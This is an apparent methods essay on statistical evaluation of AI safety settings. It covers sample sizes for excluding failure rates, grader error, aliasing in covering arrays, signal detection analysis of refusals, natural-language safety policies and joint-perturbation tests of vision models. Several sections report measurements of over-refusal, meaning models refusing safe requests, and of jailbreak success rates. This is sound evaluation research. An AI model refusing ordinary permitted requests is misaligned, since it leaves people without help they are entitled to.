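Covering arrays come from testing in which the same run always gives the same result. The statistics software guide *Overview of Covering Arrays* (JMP, 2026) calls repeat runs "wasteful" for that reason. A language model's results can vary between identical runs, so repeating them is the only way to learn how often a configuration fails.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts on different runs, such as a refusal on one and full compliance on another. Even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness, 5% to 12% of verdicts changed between seeds. Larsen tested no models above 12 billion parameters, and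 larger ones may be steadier.

Some of the changes came from the grader, which was also a language model. Larsen found that when one model gave the same response twice, word for word, the grader labeled the two copies differently 3.6% of the time.

Requests vary too, so it is best to treat each row of a covering array as a configuration with its own failure rate, which the evaluator estimates by running many requests and counting the failures.

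### How many clean trials exclude a 1% failure rate

Suppose a configuration fails on a share p of requests, and the evaluator draws n requests independently at random. The chance that all n responses are fine is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To exclude a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs this chance to be at most 5% when p is 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07.

Showing with 95% confidence that a configuration's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures. "95% confidence" means that a configuration with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. A configuration that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how many configurations were bad to begin with.

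| Clean trials | Lowest failure rate excluded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single clean run therefore excludes almost nothing. For larger numbers, the limit is roughly 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this calculation to eight public safety test sets. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small to exclude a failure rate of 0.1%. A product that handles a million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day at that rate.

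Each failure raises the number of trials the evaluator needs to support the same claim, to 473 with one failure and 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives figures for a simulated robot with a looser limit of 5% and 90% confidence, where the evaluator needs 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

The evaluator has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose they plan 299, see one failure, and then carry on to 473 in the hope of seeing no more. A configuration with a failure rate of exactly 1% can now pass with either no failures in 299 trials or only one in 473, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

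Requiring zero failures can also reject good configurations. A configuration that fails on only 0.1% of requests has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

### Testing 20 configurations

Suppose the evaluator tests 20 configurations, such as the 19 rows of the array plus the default. If they will make a claim only when none of the 20 produces a failure, 299 requests per configuration are enough. The claim can be false only if at least one configuration is bad, and a bad configuration has at most a 5% chance of getting through its 299 requests without a failure.

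Most evaluators will want to approve the configurations that pass and send the others back for repair. Each bad configuration then has a separate chance of being approved by mistake. If all 20 had a failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance of approving at least one would be about 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of configurations, which leaves 0.25% for each:

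0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0025, so n ≥ 596.15.

Each configuration now needs 597 clean trials, for a total of 11,940. The chance of approving any bad configuration is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%.

The number of trials this correction requires grows slowly with the number of configurations. Covering all 18,720 takes only 1,277 clean trials each. The correction remains valid when configurations share the same responses, because the chance of making at least one error is never greater than the sum of the chances of each error. With the stored-response method, the evaluator could therefore run 1,277 requests under each of the 18 generation conditions (22,986 responses) and approve every configuration whose calculated results were all clean.

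In practice, few results will be free of failures. If all 20 configurations failed on just 0.1% of requests, the chance that all of them would complete 597 independent trials without a failure would be less than 1 in 100,000. A better plan is to run more requests and allow some failures. With 2,000 requests per configuration, or 40,000 responses in total, the evaluator can allow up to eight failures per configuration and still meet the 0.25% limit. Twenty configurations with a 0.1% failure rate would then all pass more than 99% of the time.

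### Repeated answers to the same request

All of these numbers apply only to independent trials. Asking one question 299 times doesn't produce 299 independent trials, because a model that handles the question well once will probably handle it well again.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) generated 9,000 responses from each model, using 90 prompts. It calculated a failure rate for each prompt before averaging, which is sensible because responses to the same prompt may not be independent. Suppose such a test found no failures. If all 9,000 responses were independent, the evaluator could exclude any failure rate above about 0.03%. But if each prompt either always fails or never does, the test has only 90 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 3.3%.

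Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians measure the similarity of answers to the same request with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if they always agree. With m answers per request, the *design effect* is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the approximate number of equivalent independent trials. With ten answers per request and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 182 independent trials.

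Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each request its own failure rate. Under that model, with the same m and ρ, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 103 requests with ten responses each, or 1,030 responses, all without failures. If each response came from a new request, 299 would be enough.

The same problem arises when different requests resemble each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one question in several languages. Accounting for the groups made the *standard error*, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, up to three times larger. A similar increase is likely if the requests used to test the assistant are paraphrases of one another or come from a few topics.

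One remedy is to resample whole groups instead of single responses, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that allow for grouping, which an evaluator with 50 topics would only just meet.

These standard errors don't help when a test finds no failures, because the formula then gives zero. *Position* (2025) argues against the usual approximation for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points. The exact calculation above doesn't have this problem.

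Published results don't always make clear what counted as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses each, and found four prompts that produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. The share of harmful responses would better reflect what users receive, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Trials are even harder to count when a human expert attacks the model and adapts each attempt to the last reply. A hundred such attempts make up one trial, because another expert might have taken a completely different route.

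NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes performance on a fixed list of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a school cares about exactly 40 requests, the evaluator should run each of them many times. If the school wants to know about similar requests that nobody has written down yet, testing new requests is more useful than repeating the same 40.

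Evaluators should test at the temperature customers will get. Miller advises against lowering it to make the answers more consistent, since that changes the behaviour under test.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A grader can miss failures or flag good responses, and the two errors affect a clean run very differently.

If the grader catches only 80% of failures, a configuration with a 1% failure rate will have 0.8% of its responses flagged. The evaluator then needs 373 clean trials instead of 299.

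False alarms do much more damage. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of good responses. Even a perfect configuration would then have only about a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 trials without a flag. Now suppose the grader also catches 90% of real failures, and the true failure rate is 0.5%. The grader will flag

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 99.5% = 2.44%

of responses, nearly five times the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from 1978 that reverses this calculation. In terms of failures, it is

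true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

Here that gives (2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.5%.

The evaluator has to estimate the grader's error rates by having people label some of the same responses. With 200 good responses, an estimated false alarm rate of 2% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the failure rate the evaluator is trying to rule out.

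*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into the test. Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 responses labelled by the grader, plus 1,000 good responses and 100 failures labelled by people. The same grader would flag about 2.9% of responses from a configuration with a 1% failure rate. After allowing for the uncertainty, the method approves a configuration only if the grader flags fewer than about 2.1% of its responses. The grader would flag an average of 2% even for a configuration that never fails, so one with a true failure rate of 0.12% would pass only about half the time.

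In this situation, the evaluator might do better without the grader. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when an automated grader improves on human labels alone. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, people label a random sample of responses, and the grader catches 90% of failures, its false alarm rate must be below about 0.2% to meet the condition. People could instead check only the responses that the grader flags, which takes less work. That removes most of the false alarms but doesn't recover the failures the grader missed.

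The choice of grader also affects the result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders label 141 responses from four models for safety. Differences between the graders accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the overall result, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. Grading more responses with the same grader does not reduce the uncertainty from differences between graders. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading instructions roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

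### Covering combinations and estimating effects

Once the results are failure rates, the evaluator will want to know which settings raise them. Covering arrays are poorly suited to finding this out because they need not be balanced.

In the 19-row array for the example assistant, tools and the output classifier are both on or both off in every row except row 18. The classifier is on in all nine rows with tools on, but in only one of the ten rows with tools off. If the classifier raises over-refusal by five percentage points and tools have no effect, a simple comparison of those two groups would make tools appear to raise over-refusal by 4.5 points.

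Statisticians avoid this with a *factorial design*, which runs every combination of values equally often. The *main effect* of a setting is the difference it makes to the average failure rate. A *fractional factorial design* runs only a balanced selection of the combinations, often taken from an orthogonal array. According to *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), statisticians have used these arrays since the 1940s to choose the settings for experiments.

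The four-row array for three on/off settings shows that balance alone isn't enough. Suppose A is high reasoning effort, B is a system prompt that mentions a search tool, and C is the search tool. The table gives failure rates under two explanations. In the first, high effort raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%. In the second, effort has no effect, and the assistant fails more often when only one of B and C is on.

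| A | B | C | In the array? | If A is the cause | If a mismatch of B and C is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1% | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | 5% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 1% | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 5% | 1% |

The two explanations predict the same results in all four rows of the array, so no number of requests on those rows could show which is right. Their predictions differ for every row outside the array. An operator who believed the first explanation might turn high effort off and leave the real problem in place.

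In these four rows, A is on exactly when B and C differ, so the main effect of A can't be separated from the interaction between B and C. This is called *aliasing*. B is likewise aliased with the interaction between A and C, and C with the interaction between A and B. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* explains that experimenters who use such a design assume the interactions are small compared with the main effects. An evaluator looking for interactions can't assume that. Running all eight rows removes the aliasing.

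The example assistant's 18 generation conditions already form a full factorial design for audience tier, tools and reasoning effort, so the evaluator can estimate all the main effects and interactions of these settings on what the model writes, without aliasing.

Estimating an effect still takes many more responses than excluding a high failure rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Measuring an interaction, such as whether tools raise the failure rate more for minors than for adults, takes four times as many responses as measuring the overall effect of tools with the same precision, because the evaluator has to compare two differences, each based on half the data.

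Using the same requests in every condition makes differences easier to detect, because a difficult request is then difficult for every condition. In an example with 164 programming problems from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging several answers to each reduced this threshold to between two and four points. Averaging is useful here because both models answer the same problems. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to many models at once, and an evaluator could treat the 18 generation conditions in the same way.

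### What a random sample of configurations can show

Random samples did well at finding software faults, and they also allow a statistical claim about configurations that nobody ran. Assume for now that each test correctly classifies a configuration as good or bad, where "bad" means a failure rate above 1%. If 5% of configurations are bad, the chance that a uniform random sample of n contains none of them is about 0.95ⁿ. For n = 59 this is 4.8%, so an evaluator who draws 59 configurations and finds none bad can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are bad.

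For the example assistant, up to 5% of configurations, or 936, could still be bad. A sample of 299 with no failures lowers that limit to 1%, or about 187.

The 19-row array supports no claim of this kind, because its rows are not a random sample.

Real tests sometimes misclassify configurations. If the evaluator runs 299 new requests on each configuration and approves it only when every response is clean, a bad configuration has at most a 5% chance of passing. Allowing for that error raises the sample only from 59 configurations to 62, for a total of 18,538 responses, all of which must be clean.

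Testing a claim about the average failure rate takes far fewer trials. The evaluator can draw a new random configuration and a new random request for each trial. The chance of failure on each trial is then the average failure rate across all configurations, so 299 responses in total without a failure are enough to show that this rate is below 1%.

No such shortcut exists for a claim about every configuration. Suppose the assistant is bad only for minors at low reasoning effort. That is 96 configurations, or 0.5% of the total, and a random sample of 299 has about a 21% chance of missing them all. If just one configuration is bad, a random sample of n finds it with probability n/18,720, so the evaluator would have to test 17,784 configurations, 95% of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

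Making a claim about every configuration therefore requires some knowledge of how the settings work. The monotonicity argument provides this knowledge for filters that only accept or block finished responses. Knowledge of how the audience tier, tools and reasoning effort work has to come from evidence about how models respond when several settings change together.

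## How models respond to combined safety settings

The audience tier of the example assistant selects a system prompt, so the most useful experiments change the system prompt and keep the user's request the same. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models this way. Its system prompts came in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit prompts gave conditions for acting on it, and the third level added what to do in unclear cases. Each combination had three wordings, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 prompts.

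Ten of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Each received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Another language model then sorted the responses into six types, including refusal, compliance and "safe help", which means declining the harmful part and offering an alternative.

### Two reasons for refusing more

If a new system prompt makes a model refuse more unsafe requests, the model may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists also use to study eyewitness memory, separates these two explanations. It needs two rates: H, the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F, the share of safe requests that it refuses. The formulas are

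d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. *Discriminability*, d′, measures how well the refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The *criterion*, c, measures the overall tendency not to refuse, so a lower c means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

Suppose an operator starts with prompt A and tries two replacements:

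| Prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| B | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| C | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

Prompt C makes the model better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, while prompt B only makes it more likely to refuse and nearly doubles the over-refusals. The two prompts look equally good when tested only on unsafe requests.

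Gupta and Tanwisuth found that real prompts mostly change the criterion, which is how readily a model refuses. They have less effect on discriminability, which is how well the model distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer. The paper reports *partial eta squared*, the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. For prompt family, it was 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for discriminability. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily (0.188) but had no significant effect on discriminability (0.014). All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts.

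The average criterion was 0.553 for the "answer" family and 0.302 for the "refuse" family. For a model with the average d′ of about 2.4, the lower criterion raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81% and of safe requests from about 4% to 7%.

The smaller effect on discriminability still matters to an evaluator with a 1% limit. Average d′ was 2.46 for the "answer" family and 2.25 for the family that told models to rely on evidence. With the criterion held at its average, that drop leads the model to miss about three more of every hundred unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about one more of every hundred safe ones.

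There is much less evidence about the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because cost limited the refusal analysis to 28 to 30 requests for each. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe, so a different response to one of those eight changes H by 12.5 percentage points. The overall pattern was similar when Gupta and Tanwisuth used only the 28 shared requests, and when they left out the frontier models. But this is weak evidence of how any one frontier model responds to a particular prompt.

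Refusals are also an imperfect measure of safety. The analysis counts safe help as a failure to refuse, although it may be the best response to an unsafe request. The labels were unreliable here too. One human rater labeled 27 of 105 responses as safe help, but the automated pipeline agreed on only five. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna refused 46.0% of harmful requests on its own and only 8.7% inside a research agent called DrugAgent. Although the model refused less often, successful attacks didn't rise, going from 2.7% to 1.3%.

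### Whether family and clarity interact

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested only main effects on discriminability and the criterion. Their statistical model adds up separate effects for the AI model, the prompt family and clarity. If explicit wording mattered more in the "refuse" family than in the "answer" family, the difference would end up in the error term.

The published statistics do show how much room there is for such effects. The design is balanced, with one result for each of 13 × 8 × 3 = 312 combinations, so the variation divides up as follows:

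| Source of variation | Criterion | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| Prompt family | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Clarity | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Everything else, including all interactions | 5.6% | 8.5% |

The leftover variation is larger than the effects of family and clarity combined, and for discriminability it is about ten times as large. Some of it is noise, and some probably comes from models reacting differently to the same prompts, since the direction of the effects on discriminability varied between models. The interaction between family and clarity could be negligible or larger than either main effect.

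The researchers did test for this interaction in the mix of six response types, and found it. Its chi-squared statistic, which measures departure from a pattern with no interaction, was about 15,000, compared with 7,000 for clarity alone and 137,000 for family alone. Statistical significance means little with 2.4 million responses to the same few thousand requests, but the comparison suggests that the interaction is small relative to the effect of family, though not relative to that of clarity.

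The wording of the prompts is a likely reason. The third clarity level includes an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests in the "answer" family, but an instruction not to refuse harmless tasks, such as summarising a harmful text, in the "refuse" family. Moving up to this level therefore pushes the model towards refusal in the "answer" family and away from it in the "refuse" family.

Two settings with additive effects on the criterion can still interact in their effects on the failure rate, so finding no interaction on one scale doesn't rule one out on the other. Suppose an assistant wrongly refuses 0.13% of safe requests, which is a z of −3, and two changes to the system prompt each raise z by 0.4. Either change alone gives an over-refusal rate of 0.47%. Adding the two increases predicts 0.8% for both together, which is within the 1% limit. The actual rate, at a z of −2.2, is 1.4%.

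### Policies written in plain language

A customer might also write a whole policy into the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained models to follow such policies in 2024, in a framework called Controllable Safety Alignment (CoSA). A CoSA *safety config* describes in ordinary language what the model may and may not produce. The config for a game developer allows fights with blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs.

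The CoSA-Score measures how well a model follows a config by averaging a score for each response. That score is the response's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, made negative if the response breaks the config. A refusal counts as 0, so a model that refuses every request scores 0. A model that answers six of ten requests perfectly, refuses three and gives one fully helpful answer that breaks the config scores (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5.

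This score is a reasonable summary of usefulness but a poor basis for a safety claim, because extra helpful answers can offset violations. A version of GPT-4o with its safety training removed scored 0.226, close to the 0.217 of a Llama model with five examples in its prompt, even though the GPT-4o version gave helpful but forbidden answers to 24.1% of requests and the Llama model to 1.8%.

Zhang and colleagues first tried to control models without training, by putting the config and some worked examples in the prompt. The gains were modest and faded at around 15 examples. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.281 to 0.222 with five examples. Some models stayed too restrictive whatever the config allowed, while others ignored it. One wrote a story about cold beer and wine for a publisher whose config banned alcohol. Good examples also take a lot of work to write for every new config.

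They then trained models on configs built from eight categories of risk. Each config allowed some subset of the categories, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. They kept three categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of the training data to see how the models would handle unfamiliar rules:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Score, familiar configs | Score, unfamiliar configs | Helpful but forbidden, unfamiliar configs |
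|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 0.141 | 3.0% |
| CoSA training | 0.408 | 0.293 | 8.0% |

Training also helped on unfamiliar configurations. Part of the drop from 0.408 to 0.293 probably occurred because those configurations were harder, since the model without this training also scored lower on them. But 8% is far above a 1% limit, and the test covered only eight configurations, three of them unfamiliar, so it provides little evidence about the other 248 subsets.

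The best evidence about combined rules comes from a smaller test with 200 handwritten requests. Twenty-one of them mixed allowed and forbidden content, such as a wooden sword fight and a sex scene. The trained model produced unsafe content most often on these mixed requests, but 21 requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a model to judge responses against a written policy rather than write responses. Its score can serve as the reward when training another model. On unseen policies from the same handwritten test, it reached an F1 of 0.946, where 1 would mean catching every violation with no false alarms. The best of the other models tested reached 0.869.

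Another experiment changed one rule at a time. Under the full policy, the model flagged 84.3% of responses that broke a particular rule. Deleting the rule lowered this by 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. A model seems to rely on its general training when a policy leaves a subject out. Deleting a rule to turn it off may therefore have much less effect than explicitly allowing the content.

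The same changes also moved verdicts on the other rules, by 2 points after a deletion and 4 points after a permission. These spillovers are small, but either would exceed a 1% limit.

Other guards have similar trouble. *LPG* reports a test in which researchers deleted only the rule that a response had broken. DynaGuard correctly changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 64% of cases normally and 82% when allowed to reason first. The effect of a policy setting can therefore depend on how much the model reasons, so changing the assistant's effort setting may also change how it responds to policy settings.

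Jiang and colleagues also found that when they generated stricter and looser versions of the same rule, the share of unsafe responses caught didn't fall steadily as the rules became looser. The monotonicity argument, which lets an evaluator test only the loosest and strictest filters, therefore doesn't apply to written rules. They kept a pair of rules only if they were statistically confident that the stricter one caught over 95% of what the looser one caught. An operator who wants an ordered scale of written policies could run the same check.

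Rules work better when software enforces them. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) tested five policies of increasing strictness on agents' tool use. The three loosest prevented no violations, and the next two prevented 60% and 68%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 13% and then 7%.

### A grid of 48 configurations

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested all 48 combinations (2⁴ × 3) of four optional safety reminders and three filter modes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each configuration was tested on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests. A full grid like this has no aliasing, so in principle it can reveal every interaction among the five settings.

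In practice the measurements are too noisy to show the filter's effect precisely. Adding the filter Abdulkadir calls "strict" to the bare model cut the success rate of malware requests from 48% to 38%. With other combinations of reminders, the change ranged from a 12-point fall to a 6-point rise. A filter that only replaces harmful responses can't cause more of them. The model wrote new responses for each configuration, and a rate near 50% from 50 requests has a standard error of about 7 points, so the rise is probably due to chance.

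Averaging over many configurations makes interactions a little easier to detect. Without a filter, malware requests succeeded 52.5% of the time with the first jailbreak reminder on and 47.3% with it off. With the "mild" filter, the rates were 43.3% with the reminder on and 43.8% with it off. The reminder's effect differed by about 6 points between the two filter settings, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points if the responses are independent, so the grid can't show whether the interaction is real.

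The filter names are also misleading. "Mild" blocks responses with a harm score of at least 0.5, and "strict" blocks only those scoring at least 0.8, so "mild" is stricter.

A more serious problem is that the same classifier both filtered and graded the responses. In all 16 configurations with the "mild" filter, 88% or 90% of jailbreaks were graded as successful, even though the filter had replaced every response scoring 0.5 or more with a stock refusal. If the grading used the same cut-off, all of those successes were refusals that the classifier mistook for harm, perhaps because it also read the jailbreak prompt. I would not draw any conclusions about jailbreaks from these numbers.

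Storing the responses, as in the method with 18 generation conditions, avoids the noise from generating them again. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, did this with 970 requests to a small Qwen model. Their system blocks a request if its harm score is above an upper input threshold and allows it if the score is below a lower one. For requests in between, it checks the model's response against an output threshold. They calculated the results of thousands of combinations of these three thresholds from the stored scores.

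These settings interact by design, because the output threshold matters only for requests between the two input thresholds. At the original settings, 79 of the 970 requests fell in that range. Adjusting all three thresholds together cut the number of harmful requests answered from 40 to 27 out of 720, without increasing refusals of safe ones.

The improvement didn't clearly carry over to new requests. When the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the data with a 10% cap on over-refusal, the over-refusal rate on the other 40% was 14%. Stored responses make it quick to compare thousands of configurations, which makes it easy to pick one that did well by chance. An operator should confirm the chosen thresholds on requests that weren't used to choose them.

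### Larger interactions in agents

The clearest measurements of interactions come from agents. *SameFact* (2026) measured how strongly safety facts affected an agent's first action, using two ways of framing the task and two sets of available actions. The table shows how much this sensitivity changed, in percentage points, with a switch from one set of actions to the other:

| Model | First framing | Second framing | Interaction (difference) |
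|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +19.1 | +7.0 | 12.1 |
| Mistral | +9.7 | −18.3 | 28.0 |
| Gemma | +3.1 | −15.8 | 18.9 |
| GLM | +10.4 | −3.0 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek | +8.3 | +32.4 | −24.1 |
| MiniMax | +7.7 | −8.5 | 16.2 |

For Mistral, switching the actions causes a rise of 10 points under one framing and a fall of 18 under the other, which average to about −4 points. Anyone who estimated only main effects would think the choice of actions hardly mattered. DeepSeek's interaction runs in the opposite direction from the other five models', so an evaluator can't assume that an interaction measured on one model holds for another.

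The effect of a safeguard also depends on the model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that adding safety instructions to the system prompt changed six models' scores by between −0.3 and +5.5 points, while a separate guardrail improved every model by 2.8 to 7.7 points. It tested each safeguard separately against the same baseline, so the results don't show whether the gains would add up if an operator used both. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) crossed guardrails with two other settings. It found that, on average, the same guardrails helped one model and slightly hurt another, but it used only one random seed.

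A new version of a model can change in how well it distinguishes cases where it should act from cases where it should not (discriminability), or in how readily it acts (its criterion). *AgentAbstain* (2026) used signal detection theory to measure both in agents. Between two generations of DeepSeek, discriminability barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while the criterion shifted towards acting (0.49 to 0.76). GPT-5.5 had higher discriminability than GPT-5.4 (1.78 against 1.37), but it was also readier to act.

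None of these experiments varies audience tier, tools and reasoning effort in combination, though these three settings determine what the example assistant writes. Gupta and Tanwisuth set effort to low for the frontier models, and *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) changed only tool access, in a single task about transferring money. The size of any three-way interaction among these settings is therefore unknown.

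The large interactions in *SameFact* are also relatively easy to detect. When rates are near 50%, about 550 independent requests in each of the four combinations give an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point interaction. An operator with a 1% limit cares about much smaller interactions, and detecting a one-point interaction when failure rates are around 1% takes about 3,100 requests per combination.

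## Covering arrays tried on models

The surest way to judge a covering array is to run every combination and check which failures the array would have caught. Halin and colleagues did this for the web application generator JHipster. Wan and Wang (2026) did the same in *M3-Test* for AI models that answer questions about photos, though they varied the photos and questions rather than safety settings.

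### 400 ways to alter a photo and a question

A user might upload a blurred photo and also mistype the question about it. Wan and Wang altered each photo in five ways: blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast. They also altered each question in five ways: typos, slips to a neighbouring key, the letter mix-ups that text scanners make, stray spaces or punctuation, and random capitals. They applied each change at four strengths, producing 20 altered photos, 20 altered questions and 20 × 20 = 400 *joint conditions* that alter both. With the original and the 40 single changes, each photo-question pair had 441 versions.

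They ran all 441 of these for each of 1,500 questions on four open models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL), which produced 2,646,000 responses. A program accepted answers that matched a reference answer, and a small language model graded the rest. Two people checked 300 of the altered questions and agreed that every one kept its meaning.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the photo was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained scanner errors. With both changes together, it answered "Brown".

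The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes.

| Model | Questions that passed | Failed at least one joint condition | Joint responses that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% |

Both Qwen models got more than 99% of the joint responses right, but over a quarter of the questions failed under at least one joint condition. These questions failed under about seven of their 400 joint conditions on average, so a tester who tried only a few conditions could easily miss every failure.

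### What 25 more tests found

Wan and Wang compared several ways to choose which 25 joint tests to run on a question that has passed all the single tests. The strongest-first order starts with both changes at full strength. The learned order starts with the conditions that caused the most failures on the other three models. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
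|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Learned from other models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The pairwise figures are averages over 64 different arrays. Even the best of the 64 did worse than strongest-first on every model.

The arrays beat random choice, but the comparison makes them look slightly better than they are. Some edits left a short question unchanged, so the 441 versions of each question produced only about 256 distinct inputs. When a row repeated an input the model had already been given, Wan and Wang skipped it and, once the array ran out, continued with the strongest remaining conditions. Some of the 25 tests credited to the array were therefore chosen strongest-first.

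### Why covering every pair missed so much

Each joint condition in the arrays combined four factors: the kind and strength of the photo change, and the kind and strength of the question change. The kind of photo change and the kind of question change have five values each, so a pairwise array needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 rows.

Suppose a failure requires blur at strength 1 and scanner errors at strength 2. The array includes all six pairs of these four values, but the pairs may be in six different rows, with no row containing all four values. The array's 25 rows can cover at most 100 of the 360 possible triples of values. To cover every group of four, the tester would have to run all 400 conditions.

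As with the Linux faults, how many factors a failure involves depends partly on what the tester counts as a factor. If the tester instead treats the altered photo and the altered question as two factors with 20 values each, the same failure involves only those two. A pairwise array then needs 20 × 20 = 400 rows.

Many of the arrays' tests also used weak changes. A 25-row array and the 25 full-strength conditions both pair every photo change with every question change exactly once, but the array must also cover all 16 pairs of strengths, including the one where both changes are at their weakest.

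Full strength wasn't always the worst case, though. Among questions that passed all 25 full-strength conditions, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed some other joint condition. One reason is that Wan and Wang made new random edits at each strength, so a version with more typos could leave intact a word that was damaged in a version with fewer. The monotonicity argument for filters therefore doesn't work here.

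Many joint failures may still be fairly predictable. *VLTest* (2026), another study of altered images and text, measured how far the correct answer's score was ahead of the other answers' scores. If the lead is 10 points and blur and typos each cut it by 6, either change alone leaves the correct answer in front, but together they put it 2 points behind. Adding the two separate effects predicted all but 16.5% of the joint failures for which the researchers had scores.

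### An order learned from other models

The learned order did best because the models failed under many of the same conditions. For example, blur combined with neighbouring-key slips was the worst pairing for both Qwen models. To build the order, Wan and Wang counted how many questions failed under each of the 400 conditions on the other three models, and started with the condition that had the most failures. They used different photos for building and testing the order.

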